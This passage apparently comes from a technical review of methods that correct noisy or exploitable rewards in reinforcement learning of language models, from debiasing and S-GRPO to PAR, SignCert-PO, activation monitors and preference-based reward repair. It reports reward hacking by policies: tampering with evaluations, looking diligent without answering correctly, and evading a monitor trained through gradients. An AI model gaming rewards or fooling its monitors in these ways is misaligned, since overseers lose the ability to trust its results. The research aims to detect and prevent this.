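El Mansouri and colleagues also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the correction still takes effect without the variance fix. They trained two small models using reward models instead of an answer checker, then tested the trained models on GSM8K and on APPS, a set of programming problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

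| Policy and test | Reward model (ρ+, ρ−) | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM (0.216, 0.324) | 72.61 | 74.88 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM (0.020, 0.392) | 70.90 | 73.20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM (0.216, 0.324) | 63.98 | 68.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM (0.020, 0.392) | 52.52 | 59.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, APPS | RM-Mistral-7B (0.53, 0.233) | 9.01 | 10.50 |
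| Llama-3.2-1B, APPS | RM-Mistral-7B (0.53, 0.233) | 8.55 | 8.68 |

All six results improved, but the last gain is only about five of 3,765 test problems. The code reward model accepts more than half of the wrong programs, so J is only 0.237, and dividing by J magnifies the random errors along with the signal. In GSM8K runs with deliberately added errors at rates of 0.4 and 0.5, where J is 0.1, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 48.4 to 56.3 per cent, compared with 74.3 per cent under perfect rewards.

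Each result comes from a single run, and two other comparisons suggest that runs vary by several points. In the first, using standard GRPO with the Llama3.1-8B-ORM reward model, debiasing without the variance fix lowered accuracy from 76.47 to 72.82 per cent. El Mansouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the variance fix is necessary. But by their own algebra the two runs had identical advantages, so the 3.65-point gap must come from chance or a detail of the code. In the second, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0 per cent with corrected noisy rewards and only 65.7 per cent with perfect ones. The researchers suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, but variation between runs could also explain the higher accuracy.

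### A better signal or a weaker penalty?

With mean-centred advantages, as in Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, or 1.70 for AceMath-7B-RM. It doesn't change the ranking of any two responses, or the relative weight of any two prompts, because El Mansouri and colleagues use the same error rates throughout. What it does change is the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Maximising

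(1/J) × reward − β × KL

has the same solution as maximising reward − Jβ × KL. The correction therefore has the same optimum as lowering β from 0.01 to 0.0059. It also makes the gradients larger, but AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, largely cancels changes in their overall size.

A run with uncorrected rewards and β at 0.0059 would show whether the correction does more than weaken the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues did not report one, and they kept β at 0.01 throughout. They did test PPO's usual clipping, which their main experiments left out, in short runs on Llama-3.2-1B with planted error rates of 0.1 and 0.2. Clipping alone raised accuracy from 51.3 to 57.0 per cent, the correction alone raised it to 58.0, and the two together raised it to 61.0. The correction therefore helps even with clipping, but the comparison doesn't show whether a weaker penalty would help as much.

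A weaker penalty may not explain the whole gain either. According to El Mansouri and colleagues' theory, a penalty of 0.01 is already too weak to lower the end point much, so it could affect the result only by slowing runs that stop early.

Poor estimates of the error rates do little harm, because the correction only changes the scale of the advantages. The estimates could easily be poor. El Mansouri and colleagues measured false positives by altering some of the numbers in correct answers, and AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2 per cent of the altered answers. When Tao and colleagues tested the same reward model on real answers to hard-to-verify problems, it accepted 46.4 per cent of the wrong ones, even at a stricter threshold. With the rates from that test, J would be 0.453 and the correction would multiply advantages by 2.21 instead of 1.70, but the wrong answers that the model accepted would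 still earn as much as the right ones.

### A correction that needs only the false-negative rate

Gupta and Joshi describe two corrections that Cai and colleagues proposed in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* (2025). Like the debiased reward, the backward correction requires both error rates, and it becomes noisy when J is small. The forward correction requires only the false-negative rate.

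One way to see why a single rate can be enough is to give each accepted response a weight of ρ− and each rejected response a weight of −(1 − ρ−). A good response then has an average weight of

(1 − ρ−)ρ− − ρ−(1 − ρ−) = 0,

and a poor one has an average weight of

ρ+ρ− − (1 − ρ+)(1 − ρ−) = −J.

On average, good responses get zero weight and poor ones get negative weight, so training shifts probability towards the good ones. The false-positive rate affects only how fast this happens. These weights equal the raw reward minus the constant 1 − ρ−, which a group-mean baseline would cancel. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues therefore apply both corrections after group normalisation.

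Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10 per cent of the rule's rejections. Suppose the rule accepts 400 of 1,000 responses, and the model rechecks 60 of the 600 rejections and finds 12 correct. At that rate, about 120 of the 600 rejected responses are correct. If all 400 accepted responses are also correct, the rule has rejected 120 of 520 correct responses, a false-negative rate of 23 per cent.

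In a test where false negatives depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over an uncorrected rule were 1.2 to 2.8 points, similar to TinyV's. Both corrections assume that errors depend only on whether a response is correct, and the forward one failed when wrong answer keys matched the model's mistakes.

Weights of 1 − ρ+ for accepted responses and −ρ+ for rejected ones give good responses an average of J and poor ones an average of 0. These weights require only the false-positive rate, ρ+, so false negatives are no easier to correct algebraically than false positives. They can be easier to correct in practice because of the tasks involved. A rule for checking mathematics rejects many correct answers because of their format, and a small model with the answer key can recognise them with little compute. An accepted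 response already matches the key, so finding a fault in it may require checking the reasoning. If the policy learns to exploit the errors, a measured false-positive rate may also soon understate the true one.

### Trusting some prompts less than others

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, vary the correction from prompt to prompt. They are concerned with correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, and with sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Their method, S-GRPO, assumes that both errors occur with the same probability p. If a share r̄ of the responses earns a reward, the estimated share that deserves one is

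t = (r̄ − p)/(1 − 2p).

S-GRPO multiplies every advantage for that prompt by

w = (1 − 2p) × √[t(1 − t) / (r̄(1 − r̄))],

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. This weight is the correlation between observed and true rewards, and it minimises the expected squared difference between the adjusted advantages and the true ones. With p at 0.15, the weight is 0.70 when four of eight responses earn a reward and 0.57 when two do. It is zero when only one does, because 1/8 is less than 0.15 and the single success could easily be an error.

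S-GRPO averaged 2.2 to 2.5 points more than Dr. GRPO on four mathematics tests with three models. Each average covers the three checkpoints that scored best on those same tests, and two of the three Dr. GRPO results come from earlier papers. Shen and colleagues set p to 0.10 for the largest model and 0.15 for the other two, without measuring it.

S-GRPO discards a group with a single success, which is reasonable if that success is probably a false positive. But if the rule-based verifier has rejected other correct responses in the group, S-GRPO discards a hard prompt that TinyV would have recovered.

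### Correcting an average or finding the misjudged response

Suppose a rule accepts A and C from the earlier example and rejects B and D, so it misjudges B and C. The table gives the mean-centred advantages under four schemes. The debiased rewards use the error rates for AceMath-7B-RM, HERO uses the earlier reward-model scores with α and β set to 0.05, and the recheck of rejections makes no mistakes.

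| Response | Rule alone | Debiased reward | HERO | Rejections rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good, accepted) | +0.50 | +0.85 | +0.55 | +0.25 |
| B (good, rejected) | −0.50 | −0.85 | −0.45 | +0.25 |
| C (poor, accepted) | +0.50 | +0.85 | +0.45 | +0.25 |
| D (poor, rejected) | −0.50 | −0.85 | −0.55 | −0.75 |

Debiasing suppresses B more than before. Its guarantee applies to the average over many responses, and debiasing helps only if the verifier accepts other responses like B often enough. If a rule rejects every answer written as an inequality, such answers never receive the compensation. S-GRPO's weights have the same limitation because they treat all rejected responses to a prompt alike. HERO can give B and D different rewards, but its bounds keep B's reward below zero.

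Only the recheck reinforces B, because it adds information about that particular response. This information comes from the answer key, which open-ended requests do not have.

C keeps a positive advantage under every scheme. The recheck halves it, but only because restoring B's reward raises the group mean.

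## Trials of discounts for overvalued responses

To stop training from reinforcing C, a designer has to lower the reward of a response that the verifier has approved. Lv and colleagues did not settle how large this discount should be. The designer also needs some sign that this particular high score is wrong, and a way to revise the discount as the policy changes.

### The ideal discount

Suppose the true reward is 1 for a good response and 0 for a poor one, and the designer can see only a response's score s and some features f, such as its length or tone. Among the responses with that score and those features, a share q is good. If they all receive the same reward v, the expected squared error is

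q(1 − v)² + (1 − q)v².

The error's derivative with respect to v is 2(v − q), so the error is smallest at v = q. The ideal reward is therefore q, the probability that a response is good given its score and features. For a score s between 0 and 1, the ideal discount is s − q, and a negative value means that the response should get a bonus.

By Bayes' rule,

q = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b],

where p is the share of the policy's responses that are good, a is the share of good responses with this score and these features, and b is the share of poor responses with them. All three depend on the current policy. Suppose half the responses are good, and 30 per cent of the good ones but only 5 per cent of the poor ones have a confident tone and a score of 0.9. Then q is 0.86, and the ideal discount is 0.04. If the policy learns to write 30 per cent of its poor responses in the same way, q falls to 0.50 and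 the ideal discount rises to 0.40, although the reward model hasn't changed.

Experiments show this kind of drift. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's implied probability that a trained response beats a reference response with the win rate from a judge model. The two agreed at first, but the win rate dropped suddenly once the implied probability passed about 0.8. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards chance (50 per cent) as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a stronger one.

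Estimating q takes labelled, high-scoring responses from the current policy. With 100 labels, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points at q = 0.86, and each additional combination of features needs its own sample. Training then moves the policy towards the scores the designer has just measured, so the labels go out of date where they matter most. A small bonus for low-scored responses has less of this problem, because the policy writes fewer of them as training continues. Exploited errors become common, however, so they are easy to find in a sample.

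### A discount for missing phrases

The reasoning-phrase score could serve as the feature. Suppose a designer multiplies every score above 0.5 by

1 − k(1 − phrase score),

where k sets the strength of the discount. The table applies this to the four responses and adds E, a terse good answer that contains none of the phrases.

| Response | Reward-model score | Phrase score | k = 0.5 | k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
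| A (good) | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B (good) | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C (poor) | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| D (poor) | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| E (good, terse) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 |

At k = 0.5, C's reward falls from 0.70 to 0.42 but is still higher than B's. In the original group of four, C's advantage is +0.04, so training still reinforces it slightly. A's reward falls by 0.20, and E's falls by half.

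Ranking C below B requires a factor on C under 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, and so a k of at least 0.72. At k = 0.75, B and C are in the right order, but E, the response with the highest score, drops below both. The threshold also creates a much larger jump than the bonus, which was at most 0.1. At k = 0.5, a response that scores 0.51 without any phrases falls to 0.255, far below an equally terse one that scores 0.49.

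### Flattening the top of the scale

A designer can also do without a detector and make very high scores worth less to everyone. Fu and colleagues call their version Preference As Reward (PAR). For each prompt it takes one or more reference responses, subtracts the reference score from the new response's score, and passes the difference through a sigmoid:

reward = σ(r − r_ref).

PAR averages the results when it uses several references. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this reward is the probability that a judge would prefer the new response to the reference. It can't exceed 1, and it rises more slowly as it nears 1. Raising the centred score from 0 to 1 adds 0.231 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.011.

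In the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β at 0.1, one extra point of raw score multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. If the raw score is first passed through a sigmoid, raising it from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by 10, but raising it from 4 to 5 multiplies them by only 1.12, so the policy gains little by going further into the range where the reward model is least reliable.

The design follows two principles that Fu and colleagues drew from PPO runs: the reward should have an upper limit, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. A curve that rose slowly and levelled off abruptly led to lower win rates early in training and reward hacking later. Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards also make PPO's value function harder to learn, which makes the advantages erratic.

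They compared PAR with seven alternatives on Gemma2-2B, using a reward model that was about 70 per cent accurate. The table gives percentage win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one pass through the data.

| Method | How it changes the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped PPO | no change | 0.4 |
| Clip | limits it to one standard deviation from a running mean | 0.0 |
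| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − a high reference score) | 53.8 |
| WARM | averages the weights of five reward models | 63.2 |
| Minmax | rescales it by the running minimum and maximum | 70.9 |
| PAR | σ(r − r_ref) | 75.4 |

The other three alternatives also ended near zero. Clip probably failed because its limits follow the running mean and so rise with the policy's scores, whereas PAR's references stay fixed. The log-sigmoid is as flat as PAR at the top, where both rise by 0.011 for a step from 4 to 5. But it measures from the 85th percentile of the reference scores, so it levels off later, and it has no lower limit.

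PAR's lead over Minmax is 4.4 points, or 3.8 after adjusting for length, less than the "at least 5" in the paper's abstract. PAR's advantage also depends on when training stops. When Fu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint instead of its last, unshaped PPO won 70.5 per cent of length-adjusted comparisons and PAR won 69.4. PAR therefore makes a good stopping point easier to find, but does not produce a better policy than stopping unshaped PPO at the right time. PAR's performance also held up through a second pass of training, while Minmax and WARM declined. Fu and colleagues accept that reward hacking still occurs if training runs long enough.

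PAR helps less with GRPO. Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking in their GRPO runs, with or without PAR, and PAR did only slightly better late in training. Standard GRPO can also undo the sigmoid's flattening of high scores, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a group contains two responses with centred scores of 4 and 5, their advantages are −1 and +1 whether or not a sigmoid is applied first.

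Like any transformation that preserves order, PAR can't move B above C. Its drawback is that it gives excellent responses hardly more reward than good ones.

Comparing with a reference is a slightly older idea. Contrastive rewards, a 2024 method that Fu and colleagues list among earlier forms of shaping, subtract the average score of some baseline responses to the same prompt from each response's score. This makes easy and hard prompts comparable for PPO, but it can't discount one response to a prompt relative to another, because the same amount is subtracted from both.

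### Penalties for uncertain scores

Another group of methods discounts scores that the reward model has little basis for. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation, from 2024, trains several reward models and subtracts a multiple of the variance of their scores from the average score. It needs several models in memory, and it misses errors they share. AdvPO, also from 2024, estimates uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model but requires that model's training data.

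Ono and colleagues propose a method that needs neither, called Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO). A reward model's last layer multiplies a vector of features h by a vector of weights w. With a group-mean baseline, a response's advantage is therefore

A = w · (h − h̄),

where h̄ is the average feature vector of the group. Changing w by a small vector δ changes the advantage by at most ‖δ‖ × ‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that could flip its sign is

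Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO assumes that w could be wrong by up to ε and uses the least favourable advantage, A(1 − ε/Δ). Suppose two responses have an advantage of +0.2, but one lies at a distance of 1 from the group's average features and the other at a distance of 4. With ε at 0.1, the first response's advantage falls to +0.1 and the second's to −0.2, so training suppresses the second response. The same rule applies to negative advantages, so the method compensates for fragile low scores as well as discounting fragile high ones.

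Ono and colleagues used a stronger "gold" model instead of human judgement to label the data for the reward model and to evaluate the trained policies. The table gives win rates in per cent against human-written reference responses on a summarisation task (TL;DR) and general instructions (AlpacaFarm).

| Method | Pythia 1B, TL;DR | Qwen2.5 1.5B, TL;DR | Qwen2.5 1.5B, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
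| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 |
| Dr. GRPO, no penalty | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| Uncertainty-weighted ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 |

The ensemble penalty did worse than no penalty on both summarisation runs. SignCert-PO helped most where the reward model was weak, and made no clear difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on TL;DR. SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty, since both it and Dr. GRPO collapsed when Ono and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001.

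The discount's size depends on a setting for the fraction of each batch to reverse. In one set of runs, that fraction was 40 per cent. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using the gold model's evaluations, so the trial assumes some access to the trusted judgement that the reward model was meant to replace. The rule can also miss a serious error, because a poor response that scores far above its group has a large advantage, which is hard to reverse.

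### Paying for a match only once

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that follow written instructions in video games. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, compared the agent's recent behaviour with the instruction and rewarded similarity. It gave overly high scores to behaviour that completed only part of an instruction or followed the steps in the wrong order, such as doing maintenance before switching off the machine.

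To find out which errors matter more, Huang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with two artificial reward sources. One withheld the reward at some of the correct subgoals. The other rewarded every correct subgoal but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at some wrong locations. These false positives lowered the final score more than the missing rewards did. However, the comparison is uneven because the error rate was a percentage of the subgoals in the first case and of the whole map in the second, so the same rate may have meant many more errors in the second. They also acknowledge that true rewards are very rare in their tasks, which may exaggerate the harm of false positives.

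Their remedy, BiMI, pays at most once for each instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Paying once removes the incentive to go round in circles that Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent discovered. The threshold comes from examples of correct behaviour, so it guarantees that most correct behaviour still qualifies. It doesn't guarantee that few errors do. BiMI then subtracts the frequency with which the model recognised the same instruction during the previous round of training:

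reward = max(1 − frequency, 0) above the threshold, and 0 below it.

If the model classifies 30 per cent of all steps as showing the agent climbing a ladder, the reward for climbing falls to 0.7. This discount updates automatically as the policy changes and needs no new labels. But it is the same whether the signal is frequent because it is wrong or because the agent has learned the task.

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
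|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| With vision-language reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With one-time threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| With threshold and frequency discount | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |

The scores are for one of two reward models, and the other showed the same pattern. The threshold produced most of the improvement in Minigrid, a navigation task. The frequency discount helped in Minigrid and Montezuma's Revenge but hurt in Crafter, an open-ended survival game, perhaps because surviving requires repeating the same useful actions. In Crafter, every version did worse than using no vision-language reward.

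### Detecting exploits inside the model

The detector can also use the policy's internal activations rather than its text. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained small models on programming problems in an environment that deliberately let them earn full reward by tampering with the evaluation. They found a "shortcut" direction in the model's activations using 60 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. One sentence in each pair described gaming a measure, and the other described pursuing the measure's purpose. The direction is the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of sentence. Responses that exploited the evaluation scored much higher along this direction than honest ones.

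Their method, Advantage Modification, expresses each response's shortcut score as z, the number of standard deviations above the group's average, and discounts the reward only if z is positive. They tried two forms:

- additive: r − αz
- multiplicative: r × [1 − ασ(z)]

The table compares both forms (at α = 2) with a penalty based on an external judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku. It shows the percentage of test responses that exploited the evaluation when an exploit was available, and the percentage of problems solved when none was.

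| Training | Phi-4-mini, exploits | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, exploits | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| External judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Additive discount | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Multiplicative discount | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Secure evaluation, no discount | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The best discount, α = 2, makes the factor applied to the reward negative whenever z is positive, because σ(z) is then above one half. An exploit with z = 1 and a reward of 3.5 ends up with −1.6. At the milder setting of α = 1, Phi-4-mini still exploited the evaluation in 84 per cent of cases. This may be because the same exploit keeps a reward of 0.94, while honest code that runs but fails the tests earns only 0.5.

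The discount a designer needs therefore depends on how much reward honest solutions receive. Wu and Tang found that exploits took over when correct solutions were scarce. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly. When the researchers limited how many correct responses could count in each update, exploits took over sooner.

This rule is likely to penalize many honest responses, because in any group some of them score above the average. If the shortcut score is unrelated to correctness, about half of the correct responses lose their whole reward. That is a false-negative rate of about one half, which, according to the theory of random errors, slows learning without reversing it. When Wu and Tang applied the discount in a secure environment, the share of problems solved barely changed (15.0 per cent instead of 15.2 for Phi-4-mini). They describe taking the measurement at the last token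 of the prompt. That token is the same for every response in a group and would give them all the same score, so the experiments presumably measured the responses themselves.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, asked whether a detector keeps working as the policy changes. They trained a monitor on the activations that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, produced while processing examples of exploits and honest solutions written by another model. They then froze the monitor and used it during reinforcement learning. Each flagged token reduced the policy's reward, and a heavily flagged response received no reward for passing the tests.

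Over 720 training steps and three repeated runs, exploits stayed near zero, and the policy solved more problems legitimately than it did without the monitor. A simple linear probe worked about as well. A detector based on the difference between averages, like Wu and Tang's, made the reward collapse, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu stopped that run early.

How the monitor's score is used in training also matters. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried adding the score to the training loss, so that gradients passed through the monitor into the policy. By step 720, the monitor no longer flagged known exploits when they ran them through the trained model. After training with discounted rewards, it still caught nearly all of them. Discounting the reward gives the policy less direct help in evading the monitor, since it only changes which sampled responses training reinforces. However, the monitor relied on synthetic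 examples of the kinds of exploit the researchers had anticipated, so the trial doesn't show whether it would catch an unexpected one.

### Gates and ungated penalties

A correctness gate withholds extra rewards from a response unless its answer is right. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an agent that searches for information to answer questions. Its reward was the sum of five terms. One measured the answer's overlap with the answer key on a scale from 0 to 1, another rewarded answers that drew on the search results, and the other three penalised wasteful or malformed searches. After 1,000 steps, the agent had learned to appear diligent and its training score had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

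Changing the weights would only have moved the problem, Verma argues, because the agent could still earn the other terms without a correct answer. The gated reward is

F + Fσ(F) × (sum of the other terms).

The multiplier Fσ(F) is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 at F = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match. A wrong answer therefore receives no reward for good conduct, but also no penalty for wasteful searching. Verma reports that the multiplier stopped the reward hacking and that a run without it did worse. The size of the gain is uncertain, because two evaluations of the final agent gave average accuracies of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent.

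If the policy almost never gives an even partly correct answer, F is nearly always zero, so the gate rarely opens and the policy learns nothing from the other terms. Verma recommends supervised training, partial credit or easier problems first.

Adding a correctness reward to a strong penalty is not a safe substitute for a gate. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 reward functions for school mathematics. They added each one to three basic rewards for format and correctness and tested it in a 500-step GRPO run on Llama-3.2-3B. They ranked the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many answers are right with how reliably the model answers in the required format. The basic rewards alone reached 0.609, but three of the added functions lowered F1 to 0.059,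 0.105 and 0.172. All three contained heavy penalties that did not depend on whether the answer was right.

In another run, Ahmadi and colleagues added five functions chosen at random, including the worst of the three. Accuracy fell to 2.4 per cent, compared with 43.8 per cent for the basic rewards alone. The reported figures imply that the model still gave a readable answer to about 99 per cent of the questions, so nearly all its failures were errors in mathematics rather than format.

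Ahmadi and colleagues' explanation is that such penalties dominate the gradient before the policy has found any behaviour that earns a high reward. This can easily happen in GRPO, because if all four responses in a group are wrong and earn the same correctness reward, only the penalties distinguish them, and normalisation magnifies even a small difference. On hard problems, a summed penalty can therefore harm training, while a gated one provides no useful signal.

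The three best functions in the search mostly gave bonuses for visible steps, calculations or numbers in the reasoning, without checking the answer. They reached about 0.785. The policy trained on the step-counting bonus wrote about six lines, and more when it was right, so it was not simply padding its reasoning to reach the required three. Each result comes from one short run, and Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the functions on the same test questions they used for the reported results. Even so, crude penalties could ruin training, while crude bonuses were harmless or helpful with the same model and basic rewards.

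### Who pays for the discount

The methods differ in what they treat as a warning sign, and each choice puts a different group of good responses at risk.

| Discount | What triggers it | What sets its size | Good responses that lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing phrases | a high score with few phrases | a constant the designer picks | terse answers |
| PAR | a score far above the reference | the sigmoid curve | excellent answers |
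| Ensemble penalty | disagreement between reward models | their variance and a chosen weight | unusual answers |
| SignCert-PO | an advantage that is easy to flip | the share of each batch to reverse | answers unlike the rest of the group |
| BiMI | a weak, repeated or frequent match | calibration examples and recent frequency | tasks the agent does often |
| Advantage Modification | an above-average shortcut score | a constant tuned in trials | honest answers above the average |
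| Frozen monitor | activations typical of known exploits | preset penalties | honest answers it flags by mistake |
| Correctness gate | a low match with the answer key | the gate's formula | right answers the checker rejects |

Discounts succeeded most clearly when their target was unambiguous. In the programming experiments, a response either tampered with the evaluation or didn't, and the researchers knew in advance what tampering looked like. Even there, Wu and Tang found that securing the evaluation worked better than any discount in their trial, and they say that restricting a model's permissions is generally simpler.

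An overvalued answer to an ordinary request, such as C, offers no such target. The request has no answer key for a gate to use, and a confident tone or a long explanation may improve one response and weaken another. PAR and SignCert-PO can run on such requests, but PAR leaves C above B, and SignCert-PO acts on C only if C's advantage is fragile. A correction learned from human preferences could in principle be negative where people dislike responses that the reward model scores highly.

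Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies, including Wu and Tang's, that had tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning. Each study covered a single task or a few models.

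## Trials that learn the correction from human preferences

Each of these discounts relies on a warning sign the designer chose in advance, such as missing phrases or activations typical of a known exploit. People's judgements of the policy's own behaviour can also show where the reward is wrong. If the true reward is the given reward plus an unknown correction g, a network can learn g from these judgements while the given reward stays fixed. Unlike a potential-based term, g is supposed to change which policy is best. Most trials are in robotics and simulated control, where the given reward is usually a formula and people judge trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.

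### A penalty that grows with complaints

Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, described an early form called ITERS. Training pauses at intervals to show a user the ten trajectories that earn the most reward. The user marks any stretch of unwanted behaviour and can explain the objection, for instance by pointing to the actions. ITERS then generates 10,000 variants of each marked stretch, which keep what the user objected to and randomise the rest. From these, a network learns to predict how often the user has marked that kind of behaviour. Training continues with

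reward = given reward − λ × predicted number of marks.

(The paper prints a plus sign but describes a penalty.) The discount grows each time the user marks the same behaviour again.

One test used a 5 × 5 grid. The given reward subtracted 1 point for each step forward, gave 1 point at the goal and subtracted nothing for turning, so the agent turned in place and never moved forward. A simulated user marked runs of four turns. After 50 rounds and an average of three marks, the agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. A highway task, where unwanted lane changes take many forms, needed 123 marks.

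The designer still has to find λ by trial and error. The best values were 0.1 in the grid, 0.5 in a stock-ordering task and 2 on the highway. In the grid, 0.2 worked worse than 0.1, perhaps because the penalty also discouraged good actions. ITERS can only lower rewards, since users cannot mark behaviour that deserves a higher reward.

### Preference-Based Reward Repair

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, allows corrections in both directions. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), needs a reference policy to compare against, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

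1. Train a policy on the given reward plus the current g, which starts at zero.
2. Sample k trajectories from this policy and k from the reference policy.
3. Ask which trajectory is better in each of the k² pairs.
4. Fit g again to all the preferences collected so far.

If the trained policy has found an exploit, its trajectories earn a high reward, but people prefer the reference policy's trajectories. The comparisons therefore concentrate on behaviour that the given reward overvalues.

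PBRR separates the pairs that the original reward ranks as people did from those it ranks wrongly. It then chooses g to minimise the sum of three terms:

- **preference loss:** the Bradley–Terry loss used to train reward models, applied to each trajectory's total corrected reward and summed over all pairs
- **penalty on correctly ranked pairs:** λ₁ × the average of g(preferred)² + g(other)²
- **penalty on wrongly ranked pairs:** λ₂ × the average of g(preferred)²

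Here g(preferred) and g(other) are the corrections summed over the preferred trajectory and the other one. The preference loss makes the corrected reward agree with people's choices. The penalty on correctly ranked pairs keeps g small where the given reward seems to work. In wrongly ranked pairs, the penalty applies only to changes in the preferred trajectory's reward, so PBRR tends to lower the other trajectory's reward. λ₁ and λ₂ each equal 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so the penalties weaken as data accumulate.

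Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues bound the regret (total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds) of one version of PBRR. The bound grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that a trajectory's true return is a linear function of known features, with known limits on the features and their weights. This version must also track every policy that the data have not ruled out, and sometimes compare the two whose difference is most uncertain. These steps are intractable in the main benchmark tasks, so the experiments on those tasks omitted them and the bound does not apply to those experiments.

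A separate theorem shows that once the simpler version's trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless preferences, comparisons between all the trajectories the two policies can produce, and penalties that fade to zero. Neither theorem gives a reason for PBRR to favour lowering rewards.

### Raising one response or lowering the other

In the earlier example of four responses, the reward model gives B, a good response, 0.30 and C, a poor one, 0.70. Suppose a person prefers B. The preference loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it is the same whether the correction raises B by 0.80, lowers C by 0.80, or raises B by 0.40 and lowers C by 0.40. All three put B ahead by 0.40. The table shows the resulting advantages, with the group mean as the baseline.

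| Correction | A (good) | B (good) | C (poor) | D (poor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| Raise B by 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.40 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Lower C by 0.80 | +0.50 | 0.00 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Move each by 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.20 | −0.20 | −0.30 |

Raising B puts it above A, and lowering C puts it below D. Comparing B with A and C with D could show whether either change went too far. With few comparisons, the designer needs another rule for deciding how far to raise or lower a response. That choice affects more than B and C, because a network that learns to raise B will also raise similar responses.

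PBRR favours lowering rewards over raising them because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues hold that over-optimistic rewards cause most known cases of reward hacking. One of their examples is a racing agent that circles through checkpoints to collect points and never finishes the race. The phrase bonus, by contrast, can only raise a score.

Lowering rewards also helps the agent explore. Suppose an agent chooses once among many options, and the given reward ranks a poor option first and the best option second. The reference policy always picks a third option, which is better than the poor one. A single comparison shows that people prefer the reference policy's option to the poor one. If PBRR lowers the poor option's reward, the best option moves to the top and the agent tries it next. If a method instead raised the reference policy's option above the poor one, that option would also pass the best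 one, and the agent would copy the reference policy.

The same behavior can leave a false negative uncorrected. In another of the paper's examples, the agent moves to an option that is better than the reference policy's but not the best. People now agree with the reward's ranking, so PBRR leaves the reward unchanged, and the agent never tries the best option, which the given reward undervalues.

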